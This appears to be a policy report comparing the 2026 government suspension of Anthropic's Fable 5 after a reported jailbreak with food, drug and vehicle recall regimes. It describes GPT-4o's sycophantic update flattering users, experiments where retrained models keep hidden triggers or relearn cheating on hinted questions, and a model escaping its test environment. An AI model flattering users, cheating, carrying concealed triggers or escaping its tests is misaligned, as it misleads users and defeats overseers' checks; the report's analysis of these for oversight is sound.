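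Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives the government's case from an export lawyer's perspective. On this view, export controls have always covered intangible technology, and a leading AI model is the kind of civilian product with military uses that they exist to govern. That is a good argument for controlling the model, but it does not show that a person who asks the model a question has received an export. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

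No court has ruled on whether the bureau's letter was legal. Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued on 23 June and dropped its case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A short suspension can easily end before a judge rules on it, so the bureau could use the same letter again before any court has reviewed it.

### The officials' case and Anthropic's

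David Sacks, who advises President Trump, gave the fullest account of the government's reasons. He said that a credible partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. He said the government turned to export controls reluctantly, and only after that refusal. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

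A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials had run Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt they had proof. Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the export bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, S&P Global (2026) reported. Kessler said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, the centre had praised both the old and the new safeguards for Fable 5. Strong safeguards can still have a flaw, but the centre's praise is hard to reconcile with an emergency.

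That day, Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It described the bypass as narrow, and the flaws that Fable 5 had found as minor and already known. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all find the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap Anthropic model. If these results are right, the order did not keep this ability from China, where Moonshot was already supplying it.

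Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". According to Spencer Fane, more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

The published evidence therefore favours Anthropic, although most of it comes from the company itself. Moussouris received the report from Anthropic, and the government has not published its own assessment. Anthropic's first statement mentioned only the minor flaws, and the company did not mention the exploit code until 30 June. It also built a fix within three weeks, which partly supports the complaint that it could have offered one on the first day.

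Officials may also have had information they did not disclose. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the order was partly a response to suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this with it. If the suspicion was well founded, it justified haste much better than Amazon's report did, but it called for cutting off that group and tightening access to Mythos. It would not explain why officials demanded a fix to Fable 5.

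### When it makes sense to stop first and ask later

Few people outside the administration defended the speed of the order in any detail, but there is a reasonable argument for it. Let *p* be the chance that a bypass is as dangerous as officials fear, *h* the damage it would then do each day, and *d* the daily cost of switching the model off. Stopping immediately is worthwhile if

p × h > d

Suppose, with invented figures, that a shutdown costs customers $20 million a day and a bypass, if dangerous, would do $1 billion of damage a day. The shutdown is then justified if the chance of danger is above 2 per cent. Experts cannot reach a consensus in an afternoon, so an official who waited for one would sometimes act too late.

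The same arithmetic limits how long the suspension should last. Testers can try the bypass on other models within a day or two. If their results lower the estimated chance of danger to 0.1 per cent, the expected damage is only $1 million a day and the suspension should end. The formula should also count only the damage that withdrawing the model would prevent, which may be close to zero if attackers can get the same help from eight other models.

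Weak evidence can therefore justify a short suspension but not a long one. The June suspension lasted 18 days, although Anthropic had told officials on the first day that other models could do the same thing. Building and testing the classifier took some of that time, but whether the model had to be unavailable during that work depended on how dangerous the bypass was, and the department never explained how dangerous it thought the bypass was.

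### The order beside the trans fat decision

The FDA's order on partially hydrogenated oils (PHOs) differed from Lutnick's in almost every part of the procedure.

| | Partially hydrogenated oils | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | FDA, which Congress had put in charge of food additives | Commerce Secretary, after White House and Treasury officials had taken up the matter |
| Evidence | Feeding trials and population studies, on public file | Amazon's report and a government assessment, both unpublished |
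| Published reasons | A detailed order that answered objections | None; the press obtained the letter |
| Notice | Three years, after 19 months as a proposal | A 90-minute demand to the company, nothing for customers |
| Right of reply | Four months of comments, open to anyone | Phone calls with the company that day |
| Route back | A petition for approval, under a known legal test | A licence application or negotiation, with no published test |

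Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers this sort of process worse than the regulation it was meant to avoid, even though he opposes government approval of AI models before release. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) argues that nobody outside the talks knows what made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. An agency like the FDA must at least decide on technical grounds, publish its reasoning and hear appeals. Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing and disclaimed any licensing requirement. In July, Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow that voluntary path.

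An emergency can justify some of the differences in the table, such as giving no notice and, for a few days, hearing only from the company. It does not explain why the department published no reasons afterwards, even with the sensitive details removed. The members of Congress wrote on 18 June to ask what evidence the department had relied on, whether other models had the same ability, and who would decide when to restore access. They wanted answers by 26 June. The department started restoring access that day, still without publicly explaining its criteria.

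The lack of reasons matters most to other developers. An official told Axios that any future model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. But nobody published a way to measure that level, so a company building a new model could not tell in advance whether the rule applied. In 2015, by contrast, a food maker could test an oil's iodine value to find out whether the trans fat restriction covered it.

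Anthropic did get its answer much sooner than the food industry did. It had both models back in under three weeks, while the Grocery Manufacturers Association waited almost three years to hear that it could not keep three small uses of PHO. Negotiation can be quick when both sides want a settlement. It suits a company that has something the government wants and can send senior engineers to Washington over a weekend, but a small developer might find a published test more useful than the chance to negotiate with officials.

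### The FDA's own emergency power

The trans fat order may be the wrong food precedent for the June 2026 suspension. It dealt with a slow harm after decades of research, whereas officials in June 2026 thought they had found an urgent one. For urgent harms, the FDA can order a recall, a power it gained for most food under the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011. Before then, the FDA explains, it had to rely on companies to voluntarily recall dangerous food other than infant formula.

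The U.S. Code's *Mandatory recall authority* sets a test with two parts. There must be a reasonable probability that a food is adulterated, or that its label leaves out a major allergen. There must also be a reasonable probability that eating it, or being exposed to it, will cause serious illness or death in people or animals. The procedure then runs in order:

- The FDA gives the company the chance to stop distribution and recall the food itself.
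- If the company refuses, the FDA can order it to stop distributing the food immediately and to tell everyone in the supply chain to do the same.
- The company can have an informal hearing within two days of that order.
- After the hearing, the FDA either orders a recall or, if the grounds are inadequate, cancels or changes its order.

The FDA issued its first mandatory recall order in April 2018, seven years after it gained the power to do so. The order was against Triangle Pharmanaturals, a Las Vegas company whose kratom products had tested positive for *Salmonella*. Kratom is a plant that people take for pain or as a stimulant. The company had not cooperated when the agency requested a voluntary recall. The procedure took days, and the FDA publicly announced the order and its reasons. Most companies presumably recall a contaminated product when asked, partly because they know an order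 can follow.

According to the officials, the events of 12 June followed the opening steps of the food procedure quite closely. The government asked Anthropic to act, Anthropic declined, and the government ordered it to stop. The food procedure would then have required a hearing by Sunday 14 June, which would have been practical because Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington that day. At the hearing, the department would have had to defend its evidence, and Anthropic could have shown how the other models responded to the same requests.

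The test itself is harder to transfer because no law defines what makes a model defective, whereas "adulterated" has a legal meaning and a laboratory can confirm that a sample contains *Salmonella*. If a legislature relied on the developer's own safety claims here too, the first part of the test would require that a safeguard had probably failed to work as claimed. Fable 5 might well have met that part, since Anthropic concedes that the bypass got past the safeguard, although it says that the behaviour was harmless and that the safeguard blocks such requests only as a margin of safety. The second part would require that serious harm was reasonably probable as a result. Fable 5 would not have met that part on the evidence that Anthropic published, so the order would have lapsed after the hearing unless the government had produced stronger evidence.

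A recall power like this would be no use against a gradual harm, such as the one families allege GPT-4o caused. Under food law, the FDA addresses gradual harms through the slower procedure it used for PHOs, and a law on AI models would probably need both a recall power and a slower procedure.

Congress has begun to consider an emergency power. In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had signed the letter to Lutnick, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). They were responding to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment. CyberScoop reports that the bill would let the government's cybersecurity agency order leading developers to install the means to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. Anthropic already had such means in June and used them within five hours of receiving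 the department's letter. But it had no right to a prompt hearing, and the department had no deadline for justifying or lifting the order.

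## Correcting a model in place instead of withdrawing it

Anthropic ended the suspension of Fable 5 by adding a safety classifier, and customers got the model back under the same name. If a developer can fix a fault while people keep using the model, withdrawing it seems to hurt everyone who relies on it without any benefit.

That argument rests on six claims:

1. The developer controls every copy of the model.
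2. Somebody can find the fault.
3. The fix removes it.
4. People outside the company can check that it has gone.
5. The fix does not bring a new fault.
6. Nobody will quietly undo the fix later.

A developer controls every copy of a model it runs on its own servers, but not every copy of an open-weight model, so the argument fails at its first claim for open-weight models. The other five claims need evidence even for a model that stays on the developer's servers.

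### What reformulation achieved for food

Food companies also corrected their products and kept the brands. Crisco is still sold under its old name but no longer contains partially hydrogenated oil (PHO).

Nearly all of the six claims were true of the next batch a food maker baked. The company knew which ingredient was at fault because the FDA had named it. Once it switched to a different oil, the trans fat from the old one was gone and could not re-form in the biscuit. An inspector could buy a packet in a shop and have a laboratory measure the amount of each fatty acid. The same test would show whether the new recipe contained more saturated fat. A company that went back to the old oil would have had to buy it and list it as an ingredient.

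The inspector did not need the manufacturer's help for any of this. A model's users can't see what went into it, and two versions with the same name may seem identical until someone asks a question that exposes the difference.

### How the April 2025 update got past OpenAI's tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

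The fault came from OpenAI's training of its models after they have learned to produce text. In this stage, OpenAI gives the model a prompt, scores its answers with several reward signals, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct and another whether it is safe. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI initially judged that each change had looked helpful on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

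OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy before release. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. In a trial with a small number of ordinary users, people seemed to like the new version, possibly because it told them what they wanted to hear. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the trial results. It later called this the wrong decision.

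OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy but no test for it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that a whole section of the company's guidelines for models said they should not be sycophantic.

The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* gives a harsher account, based on New York Times reporting. It says that an internal team warned about the sycophancy of a planned update, and that managers overrode the team because they gave priority to user engagement figures. This difference affects what a rule should require, because a company can close a gap in its tests by adding a test, but if managers overrode a warning, someone else needs the power to stop the release.

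By the Sunday after the update's release, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, or system prompt, which reduced the problem without changing the weights. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. The rollback ended about five days after the update reached its first users.

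OpenAI then said it would treat deception, invented facts, and problems with personality or reliability as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version first. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected few people to notice, but it promised to announce even subtle updates in future and describe their known limitations. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose between personalities. All of these promises left the decision to release with OpenAI.

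A rollback also needs a sound earlier version, and OpenAI probably did not have one. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that one of the first signs of trouble came in March, a month before the update, when chief executive Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders were getting emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. According to The Decoder, the version that OpenAI restored was still sycophantic. The rollback therefore removed only the sycophancy that the April update had added.

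### Whether retraining removes a fault or hides it

If there is no good earlier version, the developer has to train the fault out. Researchers have tested how well this works by giving models a fault on purpose and then trying to remove it.

One such fault was discovered in 2025, when researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tried to repair models like this by training them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. They then asked eight open-ended questions 100 times each, and repeated the experiment with three separately trained models.

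The repair looked complete on the ordinary questions, with bad answers at around 0.1 per cent or less. When the researchers added an instruction to fill in a template laid out like Python code, 0.41 per cent of the answers were bad, mostly on two of the eight questions. An untouched GPT-4o gave no bad answers. So the retraining had removed most of the fault, and what was left appeared mainly when a request resembled the original bad training data.

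The effect was much larger when the researchers mixed good and bad examples in a single round of training. With 20 per cent insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave bad answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time on the ordinary questions and 22.3 per cent of the time with the template. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were bad when the user was on a fishing trip instead. Mixed data is probably more realistic, since the bad examples that slip into a company's training data are usually a small part of it.

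A short calculation shows how easily a test could miss the 0.41 per cent. If a fraction *p* of answers to a certain kind of request are bad, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If all 800 attempts use the template, the chance is about 96 per cent. If only eight of the 800 resemble code, and the model behaves perfectly on the others, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. A tester who doesn't know how the fault arose is unlikely to choose the right eight, and only the developer knows what was in the training data.

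Passing a test today also doesn't guarantee that the model will pass after its next round of training. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to cheat on multiple-choice questions. If a question came with a hint, such as a note that a researcher at MIT favoured option E, the model chose E even when E was wrong. They measured cheating as the share of questions on which the model answered correctly without the hint but switched to the wrong answer with it. This share rose from 26.1 per cent to 70.3 per cent after the training.

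They then compared ways of removing the behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy good answers. Reinforcement learning has the model write several answers and makes the better ones more likely. The researchers' own method, PEARL, also starts the model partway through a bad answer and rewards it for recovering. The idea came from an earlier finding that ordinary safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer, so a model that gets past those words may behave as it did before the training.

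| Method | Cheating right after the fix | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 new examples of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

The middle column is the worrying one for a developer, because the cheating roughly doubled under all three methods even though nobody was trying to bring it back. A company that repaired a model in March and trained it to reason better in May could restore part of the fault without noticing.

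He and colleagues also gave the model the insecure-code fault, and in that case unrelated training made little difference. Just after the fix, the two standard methods looked almost equally good, with 3.83 per cent bad answers for supervised fine-tuning and 3.15 per cent for reinforcement learning. After 18,000 more examples of insecure code, the figures were 14.82 and 6.28 per cent, while PEARL stayed below 2 per cent throughout. But on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL against a large number of new cheating examples.

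The researchers in these experiments had planted the faults themselves and knew what to look for, and the models in the second paper were small, so we can't use the results to estimate how often a commercial developer's repairs fail. The results do show that a repair can look complete when it isn't, and that a single test right after a repair is weak evidence that it worked.

### Repairs that cause new faults

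Some repairs stop the bad behaviour by damaging the model. Gradient ascent, a method in the same comparison, trains a model away from bad examples instead of towards good ones. On Qwen3-4B it cut cheating to 0.6 per cent, the lowest figure of all the methods, but it also cut accuracy on questions with hints from 9.7 per cent to 0.7 per cent. The model cheated less because it had largely stopped answering such questions correctly or even coherently. A company that published only the cheating figure could have presented the repair as a success.

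Other methods can create a new trigger. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds a training instruction that gives an innocent explanation for the bad examples, so that the model doesn't learn to behave that way normally. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked its name in the format of those 90 questions, the trained model answered "Hitler" 31 per cent of the time.

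They then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Afterwards, nine out of ten models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler when they had no special instructions. But they did so almost every time when their instructions included the same sentence, and several did so often even when told never to adopt unexpected characters. A customer building a game could easily write a line like that. The results varied a lot between models, and with a different inoculating sentence, a much narrower range of instructions triggered the behavior.

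### An update that loosened a safeguard

A developer can also undo a protection on purpose, for good reasons. At its release, Fable 5 sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model, even when the user only wanted to understand a blood test. Anthropic narrowed this safeguard on 7 August 2026. In its own testing, the change reduced these transfers by about 85 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

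To do this, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, asked internal and external experts to comment, prepared new training data from the rules, and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 still hands over questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists can't yet use it for much of their research. Anthropic believes the model could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help they could not find elsewhere.

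The 85 per cent figure measures convenience for users. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally" catch harmful and dual-use research questions, but it didn't report how many dangerous requests get through. The old block was so broad that narrowing it was probably right. But a regulator that had accepted Fable 5 in June because of that block would have been relying on a safeguard that lasted less than two months.

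Loosening a safeguard deserves at least as much outside checking as tightening one. A classifier that is too strict gives a student an answer from a weaker model, but one that is too loose may help somebody make a weapon, and nobody may find out for a long time. Anthropic announced and explained this change, which users could not have learned about from the model's name because it stayed the same.

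### Vehicle recalls carried out by software

American car makers have to make certain software updates public. In 2021 Tesla sent cars an update over the internet that improved how Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, recognised parked emergency vehicles, but it did not file a recall. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2021), which regulates vehicle safety, told Tesla that any manufacturer whose update mitigates a defect posing an unreasonable safety risk must also file a recall notice.

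Cars stay on the road during a recall of this kind. The manufacturer describes the defect in a public document, provides a free fix, and reports how many vehicles have received it. The rule prevents a company from repairing a dangerous fault without disclosing it.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) covers 2,031,220 vehicles whose Autopilot controls might not do enough to prevent driver misuse, such as not watching the road. NHTSA began investigating in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles. It eventually identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse seemed to have played a part. Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis but agreed to the recall in December 2023 to settle the matter. It added more prominent warnings and extra checks, and suspended drivers from Autopilot if they repeatedly ignored the warnings.

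The investigation had taken more than two years, while the first cars were due to get the update within days. Even so, an update sent over the internet does not reach every car. By the first quarterly report, about 90 per cent of the cars had the fix. By January 2026, 98.8 per cent had it, which left nearly 24,000 cars without it, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). A developer that runs its own model can reach a larger share of its users, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

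In April 2024, four months after the recall, NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the fix worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. The agency had also tested repaired cars with the cabin camera covered and could not find any difference in when the warnings began. Owners had to turn on one part of the fix in a menu, and they could turn it off again, even while driving.

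The fix should be judged by the crash rate, because some of two million cars will crash however good their software is. Twenty crashes alone do not prove that the fix failed. In *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), NHTSA therefore asked Tesla how far its cars had driven with Autopilot on, with and without the update. An AI regulator would need similar figures from a developer, such as the number of distressing conversations per million before and after a change.

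In August 2025 the self-driving taxi company Waymo released a software update that changed how its cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses. With the new predictions, some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were blocking it, and drove past while its red lights were still flashing. As in the GPT-4o update, parts that seemed sensible separately did harm in combination.

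In October, Waymo's engineers identified why its vehicles were illegally passing school buses, and by 17 November they had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). There had been 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Texas authorities wanted the company to suspend service in school districts, but it refused because it thought the fixes were good enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

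In November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents in which the cars passed school buses had happened after the company said its fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo owned every car and had updated them all, so a lack of control over copies of the software was not the problem. The agency now has to establish whether Waymo fixed one cause and missed another.

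Waymo was more cautious with two other faults in 2026. According to NHTSA, it restricted freeway driving while it worked on software to recognise closed construction zones. It also tightened its weather limits after finding that its cars might drive into floodwater. Its taxis stayed in service for other journeys.

Software fixes often satisfy the regulator. In June 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation into power steering failures in about 376,000 Teslas after the company had recalled the cars and updated their software, Quartz (2026) reported. It also closed one into a feature for moving a parked car by remote control, after several updates and no serious crashes, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Heavy steering is easy to notice and measure, but sycophancy is closer to driver inattention, which is much harder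 to measure.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The vehicle rules apply once there is a defect, whereas the FDA approves certain updates to AI in medical devices before the company makes them. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its first application to sell the device. Ropes & Gray (2024), a law firm, explains that the company can then make the approved changes without applying again. The FDA finalised its advice on these plans in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August.

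A plan has three parts: the planned changes, the method for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Suppose a company sells software that detects tumours in chest scans. Its plan might say that it will retrain the software on images from new brands of scanner, and release a new version only if it finds at least as many tumours as the old one in a fixed set of test scans. The company could then retrain every few months. If it wanted the software to detect heart disease as well, it would have to go back to the FDA.

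This works because the company can say in advance what will change and how to tell whether the change was good. OpenAI could have written such a plan for the April 2025 update, since it knew it was adding a new reward signal. But a plan only covers faults that someone has thought of, so this one would have helped only if it had included a sycophancy test, which OpenAI's release process did not have.

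The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction by defining a "substantial modification". This is a change to an AI system, after it has gone on sale, that the provider did not plan for in its original compliance assessment. The change must also either affect whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. A high-risk system changed in this way needs a new assessment. If another company makes the change, it takes over the provider's legal duties.

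This rule probably would not have covered the April update. A general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system under the Act, and a warmer personality does not change its stated purpose. Most of the high-risk rules are also not yet in force.

| Rule | Before the update | When it goes out | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle recall | No approval needed | Public report of the defect, with a free fix | Quarterly counts of repaired vehicles; the regulator may investigate the fix |
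| FDA change control plan | FDA approves the planned changes and the tests | The company runs the agreed tests | New application for changes outside the plan |
| EU substantial modification | Provider lists planned changes in its first assessment | New assessment if an unplanned change affects compliance or purpose | Provider monitors the system and reports serious incidents |

For a general-purpose model, the vehicle rule looks the easiest to adopt. It doesn't require anyone to foresee the fault, and it doesn't delay an urgent repair. Under a similar rule, OpenAI could still have changed its system prompt on the Sunday night, but it would have had to file a public report and later show that the change had worked. The rule would not have prevented the original update. Advance approval makes more sense for safeguards against the gravest misuse, such as Fable 5's biology classifier, because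 the developer already knows the danger and can describe the tests.

### When withdrawal is still needed

Updating a model cannot replace withdrawing it if the feature that causes harm is also the one that makes it appealing, as trans fat was in PHOs. GPT-4o's warmth may have been similar. One man told the Wall Street Journal that the model had talked him out of suicide. According to The Decoder, the Journal also reported that OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer models. If so, OpenAI had in effect given up on correcting GPT-4o.

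Withdrawal is also the better choice when a serious harm is continuing and nobody knows the cause, or when the developer won't let outsiders test the repair. When the cause is unknown, a suspension may be enough, or a restriction if the harm comes from one kind of use, as with Waymo's driving on freeways.

The hardest cases are models whose faults keep returning after the developer corrects them, because each update gives a reason to wait longer. A regulator could agree on a test and a deadline with the developer when the fault is first found. An outside tester would run the test on the corrected model, including requests that resemble the conditions in which the fault appeared, and would repeat it after any later training. If the model still failed at the deadline, the developer would have to withdraw it. If OpenAI had accepted terms like these in April 2025, it would have had to remove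 GPT-4o from ChatGPT unless the model passed a sycophancy test, probably well before February 2026.

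## What each step achieved, and what took the withdrawn product's place

Most of the trans fat from partially hydrogenated oils (PHOs) had left American food before the FDA's 2015 order. The agency's estimate of average intake fell from 4.6 grams a day in 2003 to 1.3 in 2010 and 1.0 in 2012, so even a fully effective ban could remove only about a fifth of the 2003 amount.

Food labels, city restrictions, lawsuits and companies' own decisions account for the rest, but they overlapped so much that nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Even a rough estimate is useful, because a developer or government would usually prefer a milder measure to withdrawing a model, if the milder measure works.

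### What labels can take credit for

From January 2006, labels on packaged foods had to list trans fat content. The FDA wrote in the Federal Register that this requirement had led to a significant reduction in trans fat in products. The agency's intake estimates can't prove this, because they combined what people in a 2003–2006 national survey said they had eaten with the trans fat content of products on sale between 2009 and 2012. The estimates could therefore show the effect of companies changing their recipes, but not of shoppers changing what they ate after reading the labels.

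Hyseni, Bromley and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review of dietary trans-fat reduction interventions*, reviewed 23 papers from several countries. Labelling reduced trans fat intake by around 0.8 grams a day, about as much as individual dietary counselling. If the American label reduced intake by no more than that, it would explain only a quarter of the fall between the 2003 and 2010 estimates. This is a rough guess, since starting intake differed between countries and nearly half of the papers were modelling studies.

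Restaurants faced other pressures at the same time. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), which had petitioned the FDA in 2004, used laboratory tests and lawsuits to push them towards other oils, according to CSPI's *Peter's Memo*. New York City passed limits on trans fat in restaurants in 2006, the year the labels became compulsory.

The label could also understate trans fat, because manufacturers could list zero for a food with less than half a gram per serving. Someone who ate four servings a day with 0.4 grams in each would have got 1.6 grams from foods labelled as having none, more than the average person's daily total in 2012.

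### New York's restaurant limits

Labels on packaged food don't inform people eating in restaurants, so New York City limited trans fat in restaurant food to less than half a gram per serving. *Potential of trans fats policies to reduce socioeconomic inequalities in mortality*, a modelling study of England, reports that the city began with a voluntary measure and made it compulsory after 12 months because compliance was poor.

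*Change in trans fatty acid content of fast-food purchases* (2012) compared 6,969 lunch receipts from 2007 with 7,885 from 2009, collected at 168 New York restaurants belonging to 11 chains. Average trans fat per purchase fell from 2.91 grams to 0.51. In their review, Hyseni and colleagues say that compulsory reformulation cut trans fat by about 2.4 grams a day, three times the effect of labels. But 2.4 grams is exactly the fall per purchase in New York, so the review seems to have compared a per-lunch figure for reformulation with a daily figure for labels. Laws probably did achieve more than labels, though not three times as much.

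The receipts show that the food changed, and blood tests show that New Yorkers' trans fat levels fell too. Researchers tested 212 New Yorkers in 2004 and 247 in 2013–2014. The average level fell by about 57 per cent, and by about 62 per cent among people who ate out at least four times a week, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Removal of artificial trans fats in NYC restaurants leads to progress* (2019). The larger drop among frequent diners suggests that the restaurant limits helped. But levels also fell by about 51 per cent among people who ate out less than once a week, so most of the change probably had other causes. In the CDC's national samples, levels in white adults had fallen by a similar amount between 2000 and 2009.

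Studies with a comparison group provide better evidence. *Removing Trans Fats from Restaurant Menus Associated with Drop in Heart Attacks*, from Harvard's Nutrition Source, describes a comparison of 11 urban counties in New York State that had restricted trans fat with 25 that had not. Three or more years after the restrictions began, the counties with restrictions had 6.2 per cent fewer hospital admissions for heart attacks and strokes, and 7.8 per cent fewer for heart attacks alone. *Trans fat and cardiovascular disease mortality* (2016) used differences in when counties' bans began to estimate that the bans reduced deaths from cardiovascular disease, including stroke, by 4.5 per cent, or 13 a year for every 100,000 people.

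That last figure looks too high. The highest estimate in the FDA's order was that replacing all remaining PHOs nationwide would prevent 23,350 deaths from heart disease a year, or roughly 7 per 100,000 people. New Yorkers ate more trans fat in 2007 than Americans did in 2012, and strokes would add something to the total, but restaurants supply only part of people's diets. Counties that acted early on trans fat may also have taken other health measures, which could account for some of the benefit attributed to the ban.

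### Denmark, Austria and the rest of the world

In 2003, Denmark adopted a national limit of 2 grams of industrial trans fat per 100 grams of fat. As in the United States, most of the fall in consumption came before the limit. Hyseni and colleagues report that Danes ate 4.5 grams of trans fat a day in 1976 and 1.5 grams in 1995, and that the law then virtually eliminated industrial trans fat.

Denmark's law applied nationwide, so no region was left without it for comparison. In *Denmark's Policy on Artificial Trans Fat and Cardiovascular Disease*, Restrepo and Rieger (2016) instead compared Denmark with a weighted average of other countries that had matched its death rate before the law, a technique known as the synthetic control method. According to TIME, this "synthetic Denmark" consisted of Estonia, Finland, Luxembourg, Mexico and Spain. In the three years after the law, Denmark had about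 14.2 fewer cardiovascular deaths a year per 100,000 people than this average. The comparison could not run much longer, because Denmark passed an anti-smoking law in 2007.

The same method showed no detectable effect on deaths from heart disease in Austria. Grabovac, Hochfellner and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Austria's 2009 trans fatty acids regulation*, reported that after the limit, trans fat fell from an average of 3.2 to 0.7 per cent of the fat in sampled foods. Deaths from heart disease kept falling, but they fell slightly faster in the artificial comparison country. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if each of 13 other countries had introduced the limit in 2009. The resulting gaps were about as large as Austria's, so chance could easily explain the Austrian result.

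Grabovac and colleagues offer several explanations, including that smoking was declining in the comparison countries but rising among Austrian women. They also admit that matching Austria with a few dissimilar countries is crude. That criticism applies equally to the Danish comparison, which included Mexico. The feeding trials remain the best evidence that removing trans fat protects the heart. The studies of bans are mostly consistent with the trials, but they do not show precisely how many lives a ban saves.

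Many governments have found the evidence sufficient. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends either a limit like Denmark's or a ban on PHOs. WHO's *Countdown to 2023* reports that such rules were in effect in 53 countries, with 46 per cent of the world's population, at the end of 2023. The latest count, in Down To Earth's *World health assembly*, is 60 countries in May 2025, still with 46 per cent of the population, presumably because the added countries have small populations.

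Passing a law is also easier than enforcing one. Resolve to Save Lives' *Four more countries validated by WHO* (2025) reports that by May 2025 WHO had certified only nine countries as having eliminated industrial trans fat in practice. WHO also recognised Portugal and the United Arab Emirates in May 2026.

### What went into the food instead

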